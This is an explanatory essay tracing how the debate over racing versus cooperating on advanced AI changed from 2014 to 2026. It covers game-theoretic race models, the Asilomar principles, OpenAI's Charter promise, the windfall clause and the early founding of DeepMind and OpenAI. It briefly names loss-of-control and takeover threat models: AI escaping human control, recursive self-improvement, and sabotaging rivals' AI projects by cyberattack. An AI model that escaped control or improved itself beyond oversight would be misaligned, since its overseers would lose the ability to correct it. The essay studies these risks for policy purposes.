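# Dominance or cooperation: how the debate over advanced AI changed from 2014 to 2026

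## What the two sides disagree about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do most cognitive work at least as well as capable people. Superintelligence is AI that would far exceed them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that humanity's fate could come to depend on such machines, much as the fate of gorillas now depends on humans. People who share his worry have since disagreed about what rival developers should do. Some think everyone is safer if one state or coalition gets well ahead, while others think the rivals should agree on limits.

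*Dominance* is the view that one state or coalition should hold a large and lasting lead in advanced AI, because that would best serve safety or the national interest. *Cooperation* is the view that rivals should agree on limits, shared institutions or shared benefits. Proposals range from exchanging information to a joint halt.

Both sides start from mostly the same dangers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists four: AI escaping human control, malicious or careless people misusing it, great powers going to war over it, and a harmful regime using it to make its rule permanent. Someone who mostly fears a permanent dictatorship has reason to want democracies to develop advanced AI first, while someone more worried about losing control sees little difference between an uncontrollable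 American system and an uncontrollable Chinese one. The control problem is also called alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as its designers or users intend.

### The range of positions

At the dominance end is the outright race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject this policy but define it carefully. A state races if its decisions about AI serve mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. It should therefore avoid slowing itself down, whether by regulation or by promise, and it should try to slow its competitors. One way to do that is through export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or computing services to a rival state. The policy rests on four assumptions:

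- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever alone controls it can dominate everyone else.
- A nation's security depends on who that turns out to be.
- Some other state is racing already or probably will.

A milder version is to lead first and negotiate later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead and then "cash in" part of it on safety work. It could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China would refrain from attacking while the United States pulled ahead, and that Washington would care about safety once it was ahead.

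Deterrence falls roughly midway between dominance and cooperation, because it aims to stop anyone from dominating but requires little trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their version mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, any state that tries to gain a monopoly on power can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, for instance by cyberattack.

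Rivals can also share their safety work while they continue to compete. Rendall and colleagues think this might succeed even where treaties fail, because whoever built advanced AI first would be more likely to know how to align it. Talks are a more modest step. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

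The remaining positions restrict development itself. Pacing, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026, means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. A pause temporarily stops the training of more capable models, while a prohibition stops it with no fixed end. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop development on demand, and then to halt frontier work until researchers can justify confidence that it is safe to resume. They acknowledge that this could take decades.

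Supporters of cooperation also disagree about institutions. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared a non-proliferation regime, a regime based on verification and an international monopoly, and concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible. The monopoly would create the commanding lead that supporters of dominance want, but under joint ownership.

A person's position on this range depends heavily on two estimates: how hard alignment is and how soon transformative AI will arrive. In *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024) favour cooperative regulation if alignment is easy and there is plenty of time. If alignment is easy but transformative AI is less than five years away, they see a stronger case for a national lead, because diplomacy may not keep up. If alignment is very hard and time is fairly short, they favour a moratorium,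 because it matters little who builds an AI that nobody can control. They also point out that a state can switch from cooperation to racing fairly easily, but that switching back is much harder because racing damages the trust an agreement would need.

This map records judgements that not everyone shares. Barnett and Scher rate an American national project as high-risk for loss of control, war and harmful lock-in, and low-risk only for misuse. They rate a coordinated halt as medium-risk for lock-in and low-risk for the other three.

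People and companies are also hard to place on the range, so it is safer to place individual proposals. In December 2024 Martin and colleagues listed Anthropic among the supporters of cooperative development. Five months later Barnett and Scher named Anthropic's chief executive as one of two sources for the idea of an American national project.

### Three races, and the people in them

Writers often use the single term "the AI race" for three different contests. Companies compete for customers and investors. Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were heading towards potentially record share offerings while their leaders asked for a slower pace, although OpenAI had postponed its offering. States, above all the United States and China, compete for military and economic power. The third contest, often inside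 a single company, is between research on capability and research on safety, and the question is whether people will learn to control these systems before the systems become too powerful to correct.

Mixing these up leads to bad inferences. A government can slow its own companies by law, but it cannot slow another state that way. Beating China would not in itself put safety research ahead of capability research, and rushing to win could leave safety research further behind. Supporters of dominance reply, in an argument Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out in some detail, that safety researchers need powerful models to study and may come to need them as assistants, so slowing capability could slow safety as well.

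*Race dynamics* are the pressure on competing developers to cut safety work so they can build advanced AI first. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this pressure mathematically. *Race framing* means describing AI development as a contest that someone must win, whether or not the rivals are racing.

The framing fits the facts least well when it describes a race between states. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) accepts that countries compete over military AI but denies that this competition meets the traditional definition of an arms race. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia's H200 chips into China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a single-minded race. However, public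 conduct is weak evidence here, because a state would have strong reasons to hide such a programme.

The people in this debate fall into a few groups. AI risk researchers work at universities and at nonprofits such as MIRI. Frontier companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models of their time. Security strategists come from defence policy and international relations. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, includes contributions from several of these strategists.

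The American and Chinese governments also disagree. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the AI race. In Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump opposed global rules on AI while President Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The groups in the debate overlap, and *Superintelligence Strategy* was written jointly by a safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of an AI data company.

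### The security dilemma

Suppose two states both fear cyberattack. State A builds a large computing centre to train an AI that finds and repairs flaws in its own networks. An AI that can find flaws can also exploit them, and State B cannot tell which use A intends, so it builds a bigger centre. A takes this as a sign of hostility and builds again. Neither wanted to attack, but each now faces a more dangerous neighbour.

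A security dilemma arises when what one state does to make itself safer makes others less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued that states are more likely to escape it and cooperate when each loses little by being exploited and gains little by exploiting others, when mutual cooperation brings large benefits and mutual hostility does great harm, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. It also helps if defence has the advantage over attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole, 2018) was an early application of the idea to AI. The idea fits AI imperfectly, because governments can count missiles and aircraft but, as Rendall and colleagues note, cannot easily count or measure AI.

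Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, though each would get 3 if both held back.

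Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this picture leaves out much of the downside of racing. A state that races alone risks building something it cannot control and provoking a preventive attack by the state it is leaving behind. If those risks push the payoff for racing alone from 4 to below 3, a state does best to hold back when its rival holds back, and to race only when its rival races. Each state's best choice then depends on what it expects the other to do, so describing AI development as a race can affect how states act. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the claim that it is already racing becomes widely accepted.

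Supporters of dominance can cite the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, January 2026) that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that nobody had a meaningful way to enforce a stop. Reliable inspection would weaken that argument, so much of the practical dispute is about whether one state can check what another is doing with its chips.

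### Decisive advantage and self-improvement

Bostrom's term *decisive strategic advantage* means a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. It is far from obvious that AI could provide one. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book, participants applied the idea to the first atomic bombs. One thought the United States could have used them to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

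Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calculated that a small project with a billion-dollar budget would still account for only a modest share of world output if it became 10,000 times as productive. He agreed with Bostrom that very rapid gains in capability could give such a project a decisive lead, especially if they took the world by surprise. Without such rapid gains, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

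The argument for dominance is that if a country can gain a decisive lead in advanced AI, one eventually will, and it had better be a democracy. But the possibility of a decisive lead also supports cooperation, because it gives the losing side a reason to attack before the race ends and could give the winning country's leaders enough power to become dictators. If no lead would be decisive, losing would be less harmful and countries would have less reason to race.

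*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building better ones. A model that writes code and runs experiments helps its makers finish the next model sooner, and that model helps even more. If the gains compound quickly enough, they lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which a lead of a few months might become overwhelming. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors on its own.

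Aschenbrenner concluded from this prospect that the United States needed a lead before the explosion began, so that it could spare time for alignment when it came. The same prospect can equally support the opposite conclusion, because rapid self-improvement leaves very little time for testing, and a state that sees it begin in a rival's laboratory has a strong motive to strike. When company leaders called for restraint in September 2026, Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, linked the alarm to self-improving AI.

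### How to tell what changed someone's mind

Since the same ideas can support either side, a person's argument may not show why they changed position. Four tests can help identify the cause. First, the supposed cause has to come before the change. Second, the person should have named it, preferably at the time. Third, other people exposed to the same cause should have changed their positions in the same direction. If one company leader asked for limits after seeing a new model, but five equally well-informed leaders did not change their positions, something else probably influenced that leader. Fourth, the person's own interests should not explain the change better.

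Interests are the hardest of these to judge. Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the lobbying behind the race story comes from the technology industry, which they compare to earlier groups that had privileged information and a stake in exaggerating foreign threats. Calls for restraint can also be self-serving, since limiting the pace of development may suit a company that is already ahead. But an interest can explain why someone changed position in a particular year only if the interest changed too.

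### The ten cases

1. **2014–2020:** Bostrom's common good principle, that superintelligence should serve all humanity, and other early proposals to avoid a race and share the gains.
2. **2010–2022:** People worried about AI risk found companies that compete to build advanced AI.
3. **2017–2022:** International relations scholars debate the arms-race comparison, and the first official race strategy appears.
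4. **2023:** Company leaders ask for international institutions to oversee advanced AI.
5. **2024–early 2025:** Company leaders turn to a contest of democracies against autocracies, including Amodei's "entente" of democracies that would lead first and then share benefits in return for support.
6. **2024–2025:** The strategists' case for winning becomes American policy.
7. **2025:** Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterring any bid for AI dominance.
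8. **2023–2026:** Campaigners press for a pause and then for a halt to superintelligence.
9. **September 2026:** The leaders of rival frontier companies call for a slower pace.
10. **Autumn 2026:** Washington and Beijing agree on a channel for AI incidents, without agreeing to slow down.

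## Early principles: avoid a race and share the gains, 2014 to 2020

In 2014 nobody knew which company or country would build superintelligence first, or whether anyone would. Bostrom saw this uncertainty as an opportunity, because competitors who do not know who will win have reason to agree in advance on how to run the race and share the gains. Most proposals from researchers and companies over the next six years favored cooperation, although the best-known mathematical model of the period also gives some support to pursuing dominance.

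### Why Bostrom wanted to start early

Suppose two laboratories are each about a year away from superintelligence, and each would like to spend six months on testing. If the first to finish gains most of the benefits, each has a reason to test for only five months in case the other does the same, and then for only four. Both end up testing less than they wanted, even if neither is reckless. Bostrom feared race dynamics of this kind, though they need not eliminate precautions entirely. *Superintelligence 28*, a later session of Katja Grace's online reading group, points out that a team that ignored safety altogether would be competing to take over a world worth nothing, so it would often prefer a smaller chance of winning something valuable.

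Bostrom thought collaboration would have other benefits. Progress would be slower, leaving more time to respond to problems. Rivals could share ideas about safety and would do each other less damage. The outcome would probably be fairer, and he suspected that rivals would accept a fair division more readily than one might expect, because each extra unit of wealth usually benefits people less. Someone who can have half of an enormous fortune for certain has little reason to stake it on an even chance of the whole. But he cautioned that future wealth might buy things people do not tire of, such as more years of life, which would make the gamble more attractive.

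The case for starting to cooperate early is that nobody yet knows who will develop advanced AI first. Ten people who each hold a lottery ticket can easily agree to split the jackpot before the draw, since each expects to gain about as much as the others, but the winner has little reason to agree afterward. In 2014, however, few people took the prospect of advanced AI seriously, so governments were not going to negotiate a treaty about it. Bostrom therefore looked for a kind of collaboration that needed no formal agreement and would not speed up AI research.

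Bostrom's answer was the common good principle. Developers should build superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity", and it should serve "widely shared ethical ideals". The principle does not restrict who builds it, and Bostrom said explicitly that companies could still make a profit. It also allows a state to win the race outright, provided that the state shares the benefits and does not impose its own ideals.

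Bostrom expected individuals and organisations to adopt the principle voluntarily at first, and hoped that laws and treaties would follow. He accepted that his wording was vague and would eventually have to become verifiable requirements. He suggested, for example, that a company could promise to give humanity as a whole any profits above a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year. States could make a similar promise about any national output above 90% of the world's total.

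Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who commented on the chapter for the reading group, thought much of it depended on AI improving quickly once it came within reach. For instance, Bostrom's suggestion that an international project might need to be almost completely isolated from the world makes less sense if building AI is a slow, incremental process. Another participant objected that everyone would support the common good principle while superintelligence was far away, but whoever gained an advantage would be unlikely to share it, especially with competitors or enemies.

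### A mathematical model of the race

Bostrom had already worked on the race dynamic with two colleagues. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a model that the journal *AI and Society* published in 2016. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and three quantities matter:

- **Capability (*c*)** is how good a team is at building AI. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
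- **Safety (*s*)** is the level of precaution that a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (total). It is also the probability that the team's AI works without causing a disaster.
- **Enmity (*e*)** is how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 it does not care who wins. At 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. Taking more precautions therefore lowers a team's score. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it.

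Consider the case in which every team knows every other team's capability. The best team leads the second-best by *Δ*, and it chooses a safety level *s*. To draw level, the follower has to make up for its lower capability by taking fewer precautions, so it must cut its own safety to *s* − *Δ*. If it wins that way, its AI succeeds with probability *s* − *Δ*, and that is also its expected payoff. If it stands aside, the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower gets 1 − *e* from that success. Its expected payoff is then (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower is indifferent between the two when

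(1 − *e*)*s* = *s* − *Δ*

which simplifies to *es* = *Δ*, or

*s* = *Δ*/*e*.

If the leader takes more precautions than the level *Δ*/*e*, the follower does better by undercutting it. If the leader takes fewer, it runs an unnecessary risk. Armstrong and colleagues therefore conclude that the leader chooses exactly *Δ*/*e*, or full safety if *Δ*/*e* is 1 or more.

Suppose the lead is 0.2. At enmity 1, the leader's safety is 0.2/1 = 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%. At enmity 0.5, its safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the risk is 60%. The follower could then catch up by cutting its own safety to 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2. Standing aside also gives it 0.2 (half of 0.4), so it gains nothing by undercutting. If enmity fell to 0.2, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

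Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging rival projects. But the same equation also supports an argument for dominance, because a larger lead increases safety too. At enmity 1, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the risk from 80% to 60%, the same reduction as halving the enmity. The equation does not show how to get a bigger lead without making enemies. Suppose enmity starts at 0.5 and a state doubles its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 by sabotaging its rival or cutting off its supplies. If the rival's enmity also doubles, the risk stays at 60%.

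#### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues compared this public-information case with two others. In the private-information case, each team knows only its own capability. In the no-information case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The figures in the table come from their formulas, with the maximum capability set to 1, and are averaged over all the capabilities that teams could be randomly assigned.

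| Teams | Enmity | Risk with no information | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The surprising result is that the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team in that position might win without cutting precautions, in which case cutting them would only endanger its own success. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes more risks to compensate. If every team's capability is public, the leader takes more risks when a rival is close behind. Which of these two cases is more dangerous depends on the enmity between teams and on how much capability matters to winning.

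Adding teams raises the risk in every row of this table, and Armstrong and colleagues found that it always does so in the no-information and public-information cases. With private information, more teams can lower the risk if capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With a maximum capability of 5 and enmity of 0.5, for example, their formulas give a risk of 3% for two teams and about 1% for five.

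#### What the results depend on

The most important assumption is that precautions only slow a team down, which Brundage doubted in his comments on Bostrom's chapter. If customers reward careful companies, or if useful AI has to work closely with people over long periods, safety work could make a product more competitive. The temptation to skimp on it would be smaller, and over some range it would disappear.

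The model also assumes a single winner, with no second prize and no chance to catch up later. If being first brought only a temporary advantage, a follower would lose less by waiting, which is equivalent to lower enmity in the model. Another assumption is that every team knows exactly how dangerous its own AI is. Real developers disagree widely about the danger, and one that underestimated it would take too few precautions even without a rival.

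The teams in the model learn about each other's capability but cannot make an agreement. An inspector provides a different kind of information by checking whether both sides are keeping an agreement they have made. The information result is therefore not an argument against inspections, though it could easily be mistaken for one. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. They also suggested several refinements to the model, such as letting enmity vary from one pair of teams to another, and international relations scholars later built more detailed models.

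The formula *s* = *Δ*/*e* is more robust than the percentages in the table because it holds for any given lead, regardless of how the teams got their capabilities. But nobody has a way to measure enmity between two AI companies on a scale from 0 to 1. The model is useful for working out whether a change raises or lowers the risk, but not for calculating the probability of a real disaster.

### The Asilomar principles

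In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought leaders from academia and industry to a conference at Asilomar in California to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers collected opinions from published reports, condensed them into a list and surveyed the attendees before the meeting. Small groups then rewrote the principles, sometimes producing several competing versions of one principle, and a final survey measured support for each version. The organisers kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

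Several of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) bear directly on racing and sharing. Under Principle 5, on race avoidance, teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Principles 14 and 15 call for AI to benefit as many people as possible and for its economic gains to reach all of humanity. Principle 23 is close to Bostrom's common good principle, but it makes explicit what he had left implicit, that superintelligence should benefit humanity "rather than one state or organization". It still does not forbid one state from building superintelligence first.

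Principle 18 is titled "AI Arms Race", but it covers only lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who signed the principles, told the institute that militaries were already racing to build such weapons and that the AI in them would be "stupid". Principle 18 does not mention a contest between governments to build superintelligence. Principle 5 comes closest to doing so, but it addresses the teams that develop AI, not the states behind them.

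None of the 23 principles had a means of enforcement. A laboratory could endorse principle 5 and still decide for itself what counted as corner-cutting, with no inspections and no penalty for being wrong. The 90% rule probably encouraged weak commitments, because wording that almost everyone can accept tends to require little.

People could also agree with a principle's wording but disagree about which dangers were most pressing. Principle 19 is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it as written but said it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses.

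The public list of signatures supporting the principles has grown to 5,720, and California endorsed the principles in August 2018. In the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the institute's AI policy lead, Jessica Cussins, said that new norms were needed to "counteract dangerous race dynamics". She welcomed California's support for a framework of shared values, but did not suggest that it had created any legal duties for developers.

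### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The Asilomar principles called on developers in general to cooperate. A year later OpenAI made a more specific promise in its Charter, which was first published in April 2018, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). People worried about AI risk had helped to found OpenAI in 2015. In the Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with too little time for precautions. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

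In the racing model's terms, this is a promise to merge two teams just as the race between them becomes dangerous. If the other project does share OpenAI's values, enmity ought to be low, and the leader can take more precautions once it no longer has to worry about its nearest competitor.

The weakness of this commitment is that OpenAI itself would judge whether the other project was value-aligned, how close it was and what its chances were, and a company that is doing well in a race has an interest in finding its rivals irresponsible. The Charter also gave OpenAI a reason to keep racing until those conditions were met. OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocating safety and good policy would not be enough by itself. The two commitments don't contradict each other, but keeping both would require a company to spend years and a great deal of money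 getting ahead and then hand its work to someone else.

For some years OpenAI presented the promise as one of its safeguards. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, cited the promise together with a cap on shareholders' returns, which it said would reduce the incentive to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. The promise survived OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, under pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, the whole Charter "remains binding". The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that scrutinised the restructuring, also lists the promise among the commitments that OpenAI kept. But OpenAI's nonprofit will no longer have exclusive control over AGI once it is developed, which may leave it with less power to carry out the promise.

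In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive published five new principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) did not repeat the Charter's promise that OpenAI would give up its place in the race. Altman expected periods in which OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI might therefore have to wait for a while, but it would then carry on.

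OpenAI left the Charter on its website, and its five new principles do not repeal it, so Euronews (2026) went too far in reporting that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the company now rarely mentions its promise to step aside when it describes its strategy. In June OpenAI (2026) said that the new principles guided its work. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards but also said that, from a commercial point of view, "competition drives progress".

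Some evidence suggests that people inside OpenAI can at least slow the company down. According to Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model. Ordering the company to help a competitor reach AGI would be a far bigger step than delaying a release.

### The windfall clause

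Bostrom's suggestion about a profit ceiling became a detailed proposal in *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). It proposed that AI companies sign a contract to donate part of any enormous profits they made, well before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits. The interviewer in Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* linked the idea directly to the common good principle.

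The promise would be voluntary to make but legally binding once made. The other parties to the contract would be "distributors", the organisations that would receive the money and spend it for the general benefit. O'Keefe and colleagues define a windfall as income above a substantial fraction of world output, for example 1%. The amount due rises in steps, like an income tax, and each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket. They offered these rates as an illustration and not as a firm proposal:

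| Annual profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in that bracket to donate |
|---|---|
| 0%–0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1%–1% | 1% |
| 1%–10% | 20% |
| 10%–100% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profits. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing. They found no company in history that would have reached the 20% bracket.

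O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American company directors' duty to act in the interests of the corporation does not rule out giving away hundreds of billions of dollars, because courts should judge the decision by what it was expected to cost when the directors made it. They compare it to the stock options Facebook granted its chief executive in 2005, which later brought him more than $5 billion, though nobody could have known that at the time.

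They then estimated the expected cost for a company with a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion, assuming it would owe the same sum every year afterwards. Discounted at 10% a year, the promise costs about $649 million today. In 2015, the most generous corporate donor gave about $414 million, in the same dollars.

#### Objections and replies

O'Keefe and colleagues considered how companies might cheat and answered the most likely methods. The contract could cover subsidiaries, so that moving profits between them would not reduce what a company owed. If a company sold its AI to a competitor that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit. They were less confident about a company powerful enough to intimidate courts or buy off lawmakers. They thought careful drafting could reduce that danger but not remove it.

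Others would prefer governments to tax the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues agreed that taxes have more democratic legitimacy, and would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause. But they thought that persuading a few companies would be easier than passing such a tax, and that a national tax would mostly benefit the country where the winning company was based. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, suggests that countries might race less aggressively to capture the benefits if those benefits went to people everywhere.

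Competition between companies is a harder problem. Investors may prefer a company that has not promised to give profits away, so the clause could handicap the companies one would want to win. The proposed solution is to pay the distributors in shares instead of cash, and to let the company sell new shares with a prior claim on the windfall. This is not very convincing, because if new investors come first, the company can keep issuing shares until little is left for anyone else, and otherwise they still bear the cost of the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that if bad incentives proved unavoidable, the clause might not be worth pursuing.

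The clause also shares money but not control, as they acknowledged, so whoever built the AI would still decide what it did. This limits how much the clause could do about a race. A company that expects a share of its rival's profits has less reason to mind losing, which in the model means lower enmity and more room for precautions. But a government that fears conquest would get little reassurance from a share of the profits.

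### Why these ideas came when they did

Advanced AI still seemed distant, but no longer implausibly so. The 2020 report on the windfall clause cited researchers who gave human-level AI more than a one-in-four chance of arriving within three decades. That made a conference or a contract seem worthwhile without forcing anyone to change their plans for the coming year. Distance alone cannot explain the movement to avoid a race and share the gains, since AI had seemed even more distant in 2000, when there was no comparable movement. The organisers of Asilomar pointed to growing public interest in AI.

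Nobody knew who would win, either. Armstrong and colleagues remarked in 2013 that the no-information case in their model was close to the real situation. Research groups knew what money and talent they had, but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. This uncertainty is the safest condition in the model, and Bostrom said at the time that he expected it to make agreement on sharing the gains easiest.

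The small number of leading developers also helped. O'Keefe and colleagues observed that AI research was already fairly concentrated in a few companies with exceptional access to talent, data and computing power. One conference could bring together many of the important people, and a contract with a few companies might cover most of the potential windfall.

These commitments cost companies very little. Bostrom described his profit ceiling as practically free to adopt, because hardly any company would ever reach it. Some commitments could even benefit the company. Skilled researchers were scarce and many of them cared about ethics, and O'Keefe and colleagues cited a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. It is therefore hard to tell whether a company that signed wanted to restrain itself or to recruit. Lévesque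 (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, found that the leading AI companies all still claimed to benefit humanity.

O'Keefe and colleagues warned that once a company had a clear prospect of enormous profits, promising to share them would become expensive and the company would be less likely to do it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* later added the clause to a model of a race between companies. It found that joining can still be in their interest when competition is well under way, and often more so once they know each other's capabilities. Both arguments assume that a company cares mainly about profit. But some of the people who went on to found AI companies wanted to be ahead because they did not trust anyone else to develop advanced AI safely.

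## How people worried about AI risk founded competing companies, 2010 to 2022

ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023) makes a serious charge: the people who most feared AI decided that they should be the ones to build it, and their distrust of each other then fueled the competition. The charge concerns three companies in particular, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Put simply, the reasoning that critics have in mind goes like this:

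1. Somebody will build AGI whether or not we do.
2. Whoever builds it first will have great influence over what happens next.
3. We would be more careful than the people who will otherwise get there first.
4. So we should build it ourselves, and we have to be at or near the front for our care to matter.

Step 3 is the weak point, because any group can believe it about itself. Each new company also makes step 1 look more certain to everyone else. The three foundings fit this pattern to different degrees.

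### DeepMind: introductions, money and a safety agreement

Demis Hassabis first presented DeepMind in public in August 2010, at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, ran the conference, and the investor Peter Thiel funded it. According to Hodson's 2019 magazine article *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted one minute with Thiel. DeepMind later raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Jaan Tallinn, who later co-founded the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor and adviser, and Elon Musk also invested.

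People concerned about AI risk gave DeepMind an audience and some of its first money when few others took AGI seriously, but this does not mean that fear of AI motivated its founding. DeepMind's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Thiel said in 2009 that his greatest worry was that superintelligence would take too long to arrive. Nobody in Hodson's account argued that DeepMind had to beat a less careful rival.

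Concern about safety is clearer in DeepMind's sale to Google in January 2014, for $600 million according to Hodson. Hassabis had enough cash to stay independent, but Google could offer far more money and computing power. According to an unnamed person familiar with the deal, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if DeepMind ever created any, so that Google could not simply take it. Another unnamed source told Hodson that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board.

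The agreement was meant to secure a leading company's resources without giving that company control of the result. Outsiders could not judge whether it would work, because the board's membership was secret and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about it. The agreement did not reassure Musk. According to a review of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Musk had tried to buy DeepMind and came to dislike Hassabis after DeepMind chose Google. It is therefore hard to separate Musk's fear of DeepMind from his rivalry with it.

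### OpenAI: "someone other than Google"

OpenAI's founders made the argument in emails at the time. Musk's lawsuit against the company made many of these emails public, and OpenAI published others. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them.

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, told Musk he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if "someone other than Google" developed it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world. A month later he described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement". Five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide how to use the technology when it wasn't obvious what would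 be good for the world.

Altman didn't say why he thought a halt was impossible. He promised the project would support all regulation, but suggested delaying a public letter on the subject until the project had started. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

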